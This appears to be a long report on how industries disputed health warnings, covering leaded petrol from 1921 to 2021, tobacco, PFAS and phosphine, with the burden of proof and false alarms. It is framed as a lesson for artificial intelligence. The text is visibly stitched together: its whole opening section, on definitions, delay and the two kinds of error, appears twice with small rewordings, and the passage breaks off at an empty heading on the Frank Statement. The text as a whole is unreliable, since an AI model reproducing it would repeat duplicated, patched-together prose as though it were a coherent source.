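# How Industries Have Contested Warnings About Their Technologies, and What That Shows About AI

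## What it means to contest a warning, and how we know what companies did

When doctors, scientists or campaigners report that a product is dangerous, the companies that sell it usually respond. They may question the studies or the people who ran them, predict job losses, or argue that a foreign rival will make the product anyway. Historians and public health researchers have studied such disputes over leaded petrol, cigarettes, pesticides, fossil fuels, ozone-depleting gases and other products. Some industries delayed regulation for decades, while the makers of ozone-depleting gases eventually supported controls. In the case of silicone breast implants, the warning itself was largely wrong. Since 2023 a similar dispute has grown up around artificial intelligence, though some of the companies building it also give the warnings.

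In this report, a *warning* is a public claim, with reasons, that a product or technology causes or will cause serious harm. A *safeguard* is a binding measure that reduces the harm, whether a rule, ban, limit, mandatory label or enforceable court order. Voluntary codes do not count, because companies can drop them at will. *Delay* is the number of years between the first credible public warning and the first safeguard aimed at the harm. This definition follows the questions behind the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a summary of historical case studies: when did the first credible scientific warning come, and when did the responsible bodies act on it? Dating both the warning and the safeguard takes judgement, since people can disagree, for example, about which early study was credible.

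*Internal knowledge* is what a company's own research and staff had concluded about the harm, whatever the company said in public. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In 1961 the head of toxicology for one of DuPont's brands knew that these chemicals could enlarge rats' livers at low doses, and advised handling them with "extreme care". In 1980 DuPont and its fellow manufacturer 3M learned that two of eight DuPont employees who had been pregnant while working there had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. Two cases in eight prove very little by themselves, but the employees would presumably have wanted to know about them. DuPont told its workforce that it knew of no evidence of exposure at harmful levels.

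The PFAS case also shows a weakness in Delay as a measure. Delay is counted from a *public* warning, so a company that withholds its findings for twenty years can make its Delay look shorter.

*Manufactured doubt* is deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to make a harm look less certain than the speaker knows it to be. Scientists routinely criticize one another's studies, and Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff (2021), in *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire*, call thoughtful critique a necessary part of science. A company that questions a study in good faith is doing the same thing. Showing that it manufactured doubt therefore requires some evidence of what its people believed at the time.

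### Why delay is cheaper than winning the argument

A company under suspicion does not have to win the dispute. Much depends on the *burden of proof*, which is the question of which side must make its case before anyone acts or refuses to act. For many chemicals, the regulator bears the burden. A committee of the US National Research Council called this default the "untested chemical assumption", meaning that a chemical counts as harmless until scientific evidence shows otherwise.

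Under that default, the regulator needs enough evidence to justify a rule, and often to defend it in court. The company only needs to keep the evidence below that threshold, which it can do one objection at a time, by asking for a longer study, a better measure of exposure, or another review. It does not need to show that the product is safe, which would be hard to do. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Meanwhile the product stays on sale. If it earns a hundred million dollars a year and keeping the question open costs five million, the spending is profitable every year, whether or not the product is harmful.

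The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once proposed a much lower exposure limit for phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. According to Chartres and colleagues, a lobbying group formed by the tobacco industry went to Congress, argued at the agency's stakeholder meetings that the proposal lacked "sound science", and hired a former EPA scientist to publish an article playing down the risk. The agency dropped the new standard without anyone having to prove phosphine harmless.

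When a product must be shown to be safe before it can be sold, doubt about its safety can keep it off the market. The United States requires official approval for irradiating food to kill germs. After some animal studies raised concerns, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and gave no further approvals until the 1980s, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

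Regulators have their own reasons for waiting. Hansen and Tickner, drawing on Ozonoff and Boden, note that an agency that acknowledges a hazard must then do something about it, may be blamed for not acting sooner, and can expect the industry to accuse it of creating hysteria. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to both vested interests and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that one thing causes another, and the delay does the same harm to people exposed in the meantime whichever group is responsible.

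### Two ways to be wrong

People deciding whether to act on a warning can make two mistakes. They can act on a warning that later evidence does not support (a *false alarm*), or they can ignore a warning that is true. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* treats regulation as balancing the harms of these two mistakes while the science is still uncertain.

False alarms and ignored warnings harm different people. A false alarm first harms the makers of the product, their employees, and customers who lose something useful. These people usually know at once that they have lost something, and they can organise. An ignored warning harms people who breathed, ate or used the product. The harm often appears decades later, and many of them never learn what made them ill. This difference probably explains much of the politics of warnings.

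Acting on a false alarm can harm the public. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The rate was at least five times higher among vaccinated people than among the unvaccinated. The programme cost the federal government over $100 million, plus another $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner, who recount the episode, do not think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew in 1976. That seems fair, since a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false.

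Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers, mostly critics of regulation, had presented as over-reactions, and found four false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was absent. The four were swine flu, food irradiation, the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a possible carcinogen, and a mistaken response to a maize disease. Of the rest, they judged 28 to be real hazards, including acid rain and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and 32 to be undecided. The remaining 24 did not qualify for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

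From this they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. I would put it more weakly, because the test is very strict.

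## What it means to contest a warning, and how we know what companies did

When doctors, scientists or campaigners report that a product is dangerous, the companies that sell it usually respond. They may question the studies or the people who ran them, predict job losses, or argue that a foreign rival will make the product anyway. Historians and public health researchers have studied such disputes over products including leaded petrol, cigarettes, pesticides, fossil fuels and the gases that thin the ozone layer. Some industries held off rules for decades, while the makers of the ozone-depleting gases eventually supported controls. The warning about silicone breast implants was largely wrong. Since 2023 a similar dispute has grown around artificial intelligence, but some of the companies building it also give the warnings.

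This report defines three terms so that very different cases can be compared. A *warning* is a public claim, with reasons, that a product or technology causes or will cause serious harm. A *safeguard* is a binding rule, ban, limit, mandatory label or enforceable court order that reduces the harm. Voluntary codes do not count, because a company can drop them at will. *Delay* is the number of years between the first credible public warning and the first safeguard aimed at the harm. This measure follows two questions behind the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a summary of historical case studies: when did the first credible scientific warning come, and when did the responsible bodies act on it? Choosing either date takes judgement. People can disagree, for example, about which early study was credible.

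*Internal knowledge* is what a company's own researchers and other staff had concluded about the harm, whatever the company said in public. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In 1961 the head of toxicology for one of DuPont's brands knew that these chemicals could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses, and advised handling them with "extreme care". In 1980 DuPont and 3M, another manufacturer, learned that two of eight DuPont employees who had been pregnant while working there had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. Two cases in eight prove very little by themselves, but the employees would presumably have wanted to know about them. DuPont told its workforce that it knew of no evidence of exposure at harmful levels.

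The PFAS case also shows a weakness in Delay as a measure. Delay starts with a *public* warning, so a company that withholds its findings for twenty years can make its Delay look shorter.

*Manufactured doubt* is the deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to make a harm look less certain than the speaker knows it to be. Scientists routinely criticize one another's studies, and *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire* (Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff, 2021) calls thoughtful critique a necessary part of science. A company that doubts a study in good faith is doing the same thing, so showing that it manufactured doubt requires some evidence of what its people believed at the time.

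### Why delay is cheaper than winning the argument

A company under suspicion does not have to win the dispute. Much depends on the *burden of proof*, or which side must make its case before anyone acts or refuses to act. For many chemicals, the regulator bears this burden. Etzel and colleagues recall that a committee of the US National Research Council named this default the "untested chemical assumption", under which a chemical counts as harmless until scientific evidence shows otherwise.

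Under that default, the regulator needs enough evidence to justify a rule, and often to defend it in court. The company only needs to keep the evidence short of that mark, which it can do one objection at a time, by asking for a longer study, a better measure of exposure, or another review. It does not need to show that the product is safe, and would struggle to do so. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Meanwhile the product stays on sale. If it earns a hundred million dollars a year and keeping the question open costs five million, the spending is profitable every year, whether or not the product is harmful.

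The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a much lower exposure limit for phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco. According to Chartres and colleagues, a lobbying group that the tobacco industry had formed went to Congress, argued at the agency's stakeholder meetings that the proposal lacked "sound science", and hired a former EPA scientist to publish an article playing down the risk. The agency dropped the new standard without anyone having to prove phosphine harmless.

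When companies must show that a product is safe before selling it, doubt works against the product. Irradiating food to kill germs needs official approval in the United States. After animal studies raised concerns, regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and gave no further approvals until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

Regulators have their own reasons for waiting. Hansen and Tickner, drawing on earlier work by Ozonoff and Boden, explain that an agency that acknowledges a hazard must then act on it, may be blamed for not acting sooner, and can expect the industry to accuse it of creating hysteria. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* lists other sources of resistance, including vested interests and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another. People exposed in the meantime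 are harmed just as much when the delay comes from scientific caution as when it comes from vested interests.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone deciding whether to act on a warning can make two mistakes. They can act on a *false alarm*, a warning that leads to action but that later evidence does not support, or they can ignore a true warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes regulation as balancing the costs of restricting too much against the costs of permitting too much while the science is still uncertain.

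A false alarm first harms the makers of the product, their employees, and customers who lose something useful. These people usually know at once that they have lost something, and they can organise. An ignored warning harms the people who breathed, ate or used the product, often decades later, and many of them never learn what made them ill. This difference probably explains much of the politics of warnings.

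A false alarm can harm people and cost the public money. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The rate was at least five times higher among vaccinated people. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation. Hansen and Tickner, who describe the case, do not think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew in 1976. That seems fair, since a warning can be reasonable and still turn out to be false.

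Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four false alarms among 88 cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had presented as over-reactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was absent. The four were swine flu, food irradiation, the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a possible carcinogen, and a mistaken response to a maize disease. They judged 28 of the other cases to be real hazards, including acid rain and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and 32 to be undecided, including silicone breast implants. The remaining 24 did not qualify for other reasons, such as a lack of regulatory action.

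They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the count isn't enough to support that. Harmlessness is hard to prove, so some of the 32 undecided cases may well have been harmless. The test also leaves out scares that did damage without any action by regulators, such as the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism, after which vaccination rates in Britain fell. Four is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The 28 real dangers are harder to dispute, and they make up nearly a third of a list of supposed over-reactions.

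### The catalogues of tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five industries and organisations: tobacco, coal, sugar, Syngenta (the maker of the weedkiller atrazine) and the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank of Cold War physicists that played down global warming. They worked through books, journal articles, journalism and legal evidence, starting with tobacco, and listed each deceptive tactic as they met it. They ended with 28. All five groups had used these:

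- attacking the design of unwelcome studies, by dwelling on flaws that barely affect the result;
- recruiting reputable people, such as doctors, scientists or politicians, to defend the product;
- misrepresenting data, for instance by picking out favourable results or designing studies to fail;
- talking in exaggerated or absolute terms, with labels such as "junk science";
- gaining improper influence over government agencies and laws.

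Four of the five also hid incriminating information, while only two went after their critics' personal or professional reputations.

Goldberg and Vandenberg consider the five shared tactics the most effective, but their method cannot show that, because they recorded who used each tactic and did not measure what it achieved. They are more careful about what it proves when a group uses a tactic on their list. Because honest campaigners also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, Goldberg and Vandenberg give far more weight to a tactic like hiding results than to one like hosting a seminar. They also studied only groups that were already notorious, and included no honest company for comparison.

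Casting doubt on science is a fairly small part of what companies do once a government proposes a rule. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, analysed 65 papers on how tobacco companies fought taxes and marketing limits. They first identified six aims the companies had. The companies' first choice was to defeat the policy outright, and the other five aims were fallbacks.

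| Aim | Example from the tobacco industry |
|---|---|
| Defeat the policy | British American Tobacco got Uzbekistan to accept a voluntary advertising code in place of a planned law (1994) |
| Delay it | Companies held up large health warnings on Canadian packs for 11 months by invoking trade agreements (1993) |
| Weaken it | Lobbying watered down Malaysia's first comprehensive tobacco law (1994) |
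| Foreclose future rules | Companies sought *preemption* in US states: a state law that bars towns from passing their own, often stricter, rules (1980s and 1990s) |
| Overturn it | Lebanon suspended an advertising ban after Philip Morris lobbied ministers (1980) |
| Avoid it | Companies in Malaysia set up fashion and music businesses to keep advertising their brands (1982) |

To reach these aims the companies used arguments and actions together. The arguments combined to predict a "dystopia", as the title calls it, in which the policy brings smuggling, lost jobs and an overbearing state, and does nothing for health. Only six of the sources contained the claim that the evidence was too weak, while 21 contained the claim that government was being unreasonable or unaccountable. The gap may be narrower for other policies, because most of the papers concern taxes, where the science of smoking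 is hardly the issue. The actions included lobbying, lawsuits and creating front groups, since the same argument is more convincing from a shopkeeper than from a cigarette company. Philip Morris wrote in a 1989 document that "we will need to talk in a variety of voices".

The papers the model is based on come mostly from rich countries, and some describe events of the 1970s. Researchers have since found it usable elsewhere. *Looking back and planning ahead* applies it to New Zealand's repeal of its strictest tobacco measures, and *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* applies it to food companies in Scotland.

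### Where the evidence comes from, and what it leaves out

Most of what we know about companies' conduct comes from lawsuits. In American courts, each side must hand over relevant papers before trial, a stage called discovery. Goldberg and Vandenberg describe discovery as essential to all five of their cases. Tobacco companies' papers came out first. In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand secret documents to a tobacco control researcher, and in 1998 a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states released millions more (Smith and McDaniel 2016). The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) set up its Industry Documents Library in 2002 to hold them, and later added papers from other industries.

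Documents also become public through whistleblowers and campaigners' freedom-of-information requests. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know has given the library more than 200,000 pages from its own investigations of food and pesticide companies. Lobbying leaves public records too. The Scottish study, for example, used only responses that companies had sent to two government consultations. Such records are good evidence of what a company argued, but researchers usually need internal papers to establish what it believed.

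In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2026, Chartres and colleagues used the library, which by then held more than 24 million documents from six industries, to argue that tobacco's methods had spread. They sort the methods into influence over science, policy, and public opinion. Similar tactics alone do not prove copying, since companies that face the same regulators may well arrive at the same tactics independently. Ownership is better evidence. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris owned some of the world's largest food companies, and after buying General Foods in 1985, Philip Morris installed tobacco executives there and applied its cigarette marketing methods to children's drinks. The chemical cases, PFAS and phosphine, also rest on specific documents. Wittenberg (2026), in *Paper tells how industries 'shape the narrative' on health threats*, reported that the researchers had tracked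 both the chemical and the fossil fuel industries following the tobacco blueprint, but none of the six case studies in the journal article concerns a fossil fuel company. The journal article's purpose is also openly partisan, as the word "counterstrategies" in its subtitle shows.

The library's holdings are also uneven. Its tobacco collection has 17.7 million documents, nearly three-quarters of the total (Glantz, *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*). When the fossil fuel collection opened in 2019, it held just over 1,000, which a climate research group had spent two decades gathering (DeSmog, *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library*, 2019). The difference reflects which industries faced lawsuits at least as much as which behaved badly. An industry that was never sued may have left researchers almost no documents to read.

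Even a lawsuit may not make a company's records public. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) found that over 20 years judges had sealed evidence bearing on public health and safety in about half of the 115 biggest defective-product cases. Levine (2019) told Congress that those cases covered nearly 250,000 claims of death and injury. Nearly all such cases end before trial, so the evidence can stay secret indefinitely.

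The archives are skewed in the other direction as well. People sue companies they already suspect, so the collections are full of companies with something to hide, and we can't use them to estimate how often companies answer warnings honestly. A firm that tested its product, found no harm and said so would hardly appear in them.

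## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021: the industry that held the evidence

The dispute over leaded petrol is easier to follow than most because the two sides argued before government officials who kept a verbatim record. It began in the 1910s, when Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), wanted to get more work out of each gallon of petrol by compressing the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark lit it. With ordinary petrol, this made the engine "knock", a hammering that could damage it. Kettering's team looked for a fuel additive that would prevent knocking. Iodine worked at about 3 per cent and the chemical aniline at about 2 per cent, but nobody could supply enough of either. In 1921 they tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, and found that about one part in 1,300 was enough.

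This is Kettering's account, from the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He also said there that alcohols and fuels rich in benzol gave high compression without knock, though the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply did not. Lead was therefore a cheap way to prevent knock, but not the only one. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, an online history of the additive, executives nonetheless claimed they had no alternative.

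Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead. GM, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont shared the business, and GM and Standard set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to run it.

### What the makers knew, and what they agreed to keep quiet

Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust settling in busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through letters in the National Archives. The Surgeon General asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who had found the additive with Kettering, replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data, though he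 was confident that the average street would hold too little lead to detect. That same month, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, he told a chemist at Cornell that his staff might get "painter's colic", the stomach pains of lead poisoning, and that this was nothing to worry about because several of his own men had it.

GM knew that people would distrust a study it did itself. In September 1923 it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines for one, on condition that the Bureau give newspapers no progress reports. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl gained the right to approve them. Bureau officials left the word "lead" out of their letters in case the letters leaked. But when early results looked good, GM's side passed them to the American Medical Association.

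Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The companies could not hide deaths on this scale. One supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard, and Midgley said that workers ignored warnings. At a press conference Midgley, who had gone to Florida a year or so earlier to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and said he would take no risk by doing so every day.

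New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the exhaust posed no danger to the public. The findings reassured few outside experts, and Cecil Drinker of Harvard called the report inadequate.

### The Surgeon General's conference, May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales in early May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought industry, doctors and trade unions together in Washington. He told them at the start that no federal law let him restrict the additive, whatever they concluded.

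Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl and its owners, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". At a time when the country feared for its oil supply, he said it would make each gallon go perhaps 50 per cent further. He argued that only proof of harm, not fear, could justify giving it up.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, answered by calculating how much lead people would breathe in. He had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets and knew roughly how much lead would leave an exhaust pipe with each litre of carbon monoxide. He assumed that all the lead left the engine, though he admitted that some would stick in the silencer. On that assumption, someone breathing street air for ten hours would take in about half a milligram of lead. That was half the daily dose that, by one expert's estimate, would almost certainly cause poisoning. Garage workers, in much dirtier air, would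 take in far more.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, said that a careful employer might control a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She did not believe that lead was the only cure for engine knock. She recalled that Britain had been desperate for fighter planes during the war, yet its chemists found a substitute for a solvent in the varnish after it killed 12 workers.

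Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department argued that if leaded petrol were poisoning the public, 27 months of sales should have produced some cases, and health officers had found none. Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. In the hat-making town of Danbury, he said, ordinary doctors had missed mercury poisoning in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. Henderson's argument was stronger, because a lack of reports means little when hardly anyone could make the diagnosis. But Hayhurst's conclusion was a common one, and the president of the American Public Health Association also saw no grounds for a ban. Rosner and Markowitz found that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to Ethyl while he advised a workers' health group, and that he secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government.

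The meeting's resolution called for a committee of seven experts, paid only from public funds. The first draft also called for sales to stop in the meantime. Howard objected "most strenuously", and the final text merely praised the company's decision to suspend sales.

### What 252 men could show

The U.S. Public Health Service published the committee's study in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). The committee's doctors examined 252 men in October and November 1925. Nearly all the petrol users among them came from Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages had used leaded petrol since 1923.

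| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | Exhaust without lead |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | Exhaust with lead |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Fuel and exhaust without lead |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | Fuel and exhaust with lead |
| Factory workers | 61 | Known heavy lead dust |

This work was careful in some ways. The examiners and laboratory staff did not know which men had used leaded petrol, and the factory workers were included to check that the tests could detect lead. The examiners found no clear signs of lead poisoning among the drivers or garage workers. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that sale and use were properly regulated.

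The study could not have detected most of the harms that later mattered. It included no women or children. Half the men had used leaded petrol for less than about two years, and the committee wrote that its result held only for that length of time. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5 per cent of sales in either city, so the study could not show what the air would be like once most cars burned it. The study also had only 134 exposed men, so even if leaded petrol had made one man in a hundred visibly ill, there was about a one-in-four chance that none of them would show it. Nothing the doctors measured could have revealed a small loss of mental ability spread over millions of people.

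The committee knew much of this. It warned that longer use might bring "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government never did the follow-up. Instead, Ethyl paid for the work, which went to Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired in 1924.

### Kehoe's rule

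Kehoe had set out his position at the conference. If anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public, he promised, Ethyl would stop distributing leaded petrol at once. Until then, nobody should throw away so useful a product on the basis of opinions. The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule. In practice it had four parts:

1. The benefits of leaded petrol count as facts, and the risks to the public count as opinions.
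2. Sales continue until someone proves harm at the exposures that ordinary people meet.
3. If anyone proves it, the makers will withdraw the product voluntarily.
4. The makers pay for the research that would prove it.

The first three sound fairly reasonable, and many honest people would have accepted them in 1925. The fourth made them hard to escape. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Kehoe described the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject". Anyone who asked for proof of harm therefore had to rely on the industry for it, much as outsiders now depend on AI developers for test data on the developers' own models.

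Nriagu, following Loeb, points out that the makers benefited whether or not lead was harmful at low doses. If it was harmless, they had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, they could keep selling it for the decades that proof would take. The promise to withdraw committed them to very little, since no court could enforce it and they would judge whether the proof was good enough.

The spread of leaded petrol also made it harder to prove that small amounts of lead do harm. Researchers need to compare people who have absorbed lead with people who have not, and the second group disappeared as sales grew. Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these workers were in the same plant, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too, but they ate from pottery that contained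 lead. He also put the danger level for young children at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and treated poisoning as something a patient either had or did not have. By that definition, a child with less lead and slight mental impairment was not poisoned.

Kehoe seems to have believed what he said, unlike the cigarette makers who later paid for research to spread doubt, and he had no need to misrepresent evidence that his own laboratory controlled. Asked in 1966 whether other doctors shared his certainty, he told a Senate committee that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Other men's private letters differ more from the public assurances. Frederick Flinn, who studied the additive for Ethyl at Columbia University, wrote confidentially in May 1925 that he was convinced there was "some hazard". Hayhurst agreed in private that lead had no business in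 the human body, but thought that progress could not go on under such restrictions. Yet Rosner and Markowitz found that in February he had written an unsigned editorial for a public health journal endorsing the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public, which comes close to manufactured doubt.

### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out. He then realised that the contamination was everywhere, including in the laboratories that had supplied the "normal" figures.

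In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained about 1 microgram, 2,000 times as much. Caltech quotes his conclusion that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that Patterson's faults would be on display.

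Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports that people from Ethyl visited Patterson and offered him research money for results that would help their cause. He refused, and predicted that science would shut their business down. Afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. Part of this account rests on a letter Patterson wrote more than 25 years later, and the timing alone does not prove that Ethyl caused the losses. The petroleum institute, at least, had an obvious motive to end its contract.

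Patterson had shown that the usual amount of lead in people was far above the natural level, but not that it made them ill, which Kehoe's rule still required. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead for the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it left Patterson out and had scientists from DuPont and Ethyl write large parts of the draft. The review, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air added to the lead in people's blood.

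### Acting before proof: 1973 and 1976

The EPA issued the first national health limits on lead in petrol in December 1973, aiming to cut emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule as young officials new to the agency, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that a lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job and that an industry delegation told the agency's head that lead was an essential nutrient. Witnesses warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one closed, and it was small and old.

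Resistance also came from public health scientists, many of whom thought old lead paint was the real danger to children and feared that a fight over petrol would draw money away from dealing with it. The EPA had little data linking lead in the air to lead in blood, so it dropped its original air target and relied more on evidence that children were swallowing lead in dust and dirt near roads. Car makers, meanwhile, needed lead-free petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet other pollution rules, and a separate EPA rule required filling stations to supply it. Leaded petrol would probably have declined in America without any health rule, but more slowly.

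Ethyl sued the EPA. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the agency restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel agreed, but in March 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them, which can happen before anyone is hurt. The agency could therefore act on a significant risk, and could accept a lower probability when the possible harm was worse. It still had to explain how the evidence supported its decision and could not rely on guesswork.

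*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* left the burden of proof with the regulator but made it much lighter. It did not require companies to prove their products safe, which Henderson had wanted. Uncertainty had protected leaded petrol for half a century, but it was no longer enough to block a rule.

Delay was 48 years, from the public warnings of 1925 to the federal limits of 1973. Measuring it to the first safeguard would be misleading, because New York City banned leaded petrol within weeks of the Bayway deaths but lifted the ban about three years later.

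### Needleman's teeth

Strong evidence of harm at ordinary exposures came after the court had ruled. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead for years while blood mostly shows recent exposure. In 1979 he compared 58 children whose teeth held a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth held little. None had been treated as a lead-poisoning case. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an intelligence test, after he adjusted for differences such as the mothers' own scores. Teachers who did not know the lead results more often rated such children as distractible.

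Children with more lead in their bodies often have other disadvantages, so critics reasonably asked whether Herbert Needleman had adjusted enough for these when he linked low-level lead to lower test scores. After an EPA panel questioned his analysis in 1983, he reworked it and found the effect again. In 1991 two psychologists, hired as experts by the companies' side in a lawsuit over lead pollution, accused him of scientific misconduct. His university held a public hearing and cleared him, though reviewers criticised how he had described his selection of children. Later research by other groups also linked low-level lead to lower scores.

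The EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol by about 90 per cent in 1985, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. According to Needleman, the average American child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1978 and 3.6 by the late 1990s. Even the 1978 average was far below 80 micrograms, Kehoe's danger level. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young children above 10 micrograms fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and about 2000. Some of the decline came from removing lead from paint and food cans, but petrol was the largest source removed.

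Makers of the additive kept selling abroad. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* recounts how the British company Associated Octel fought to keep its market in New Zealand through the 1980s and into the 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

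## Cigarettes, 1953 to 2009: doubt as company policy

The makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it, so for about forty years few people had evidence to challenge theirs. Cigarette makers never had that kind of control, because any doctor with lung cancer patients could ask them whether they smoked, and by 1950 doctors in Britain and America had done so. The companies instead tried to influence how the public interpreted the evidence. Lawsuits later opened their files, so this campaign is better documented than any other.

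### What the 1950 studies left open

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a British study comparing 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men of similar age in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar pattern among American patients that year. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid evidence against tobacco to the papers of 1950.

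A careful reader could still object that both teams had started with people who were already ill and asked about their past habits, which sick people may remember differently. Most of the men without cancer smoked too. Some unknown trait might also make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who later advised British tobacco manufacturers for a fee, argued for years that genes might do this. In 1953 Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, but the result might not apply to human lungs.

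In 1953 a company scientist could honestly say that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, but not that there was no reason to worry. Judge Kessler, who ruled on the companies' conduct in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), similarly found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

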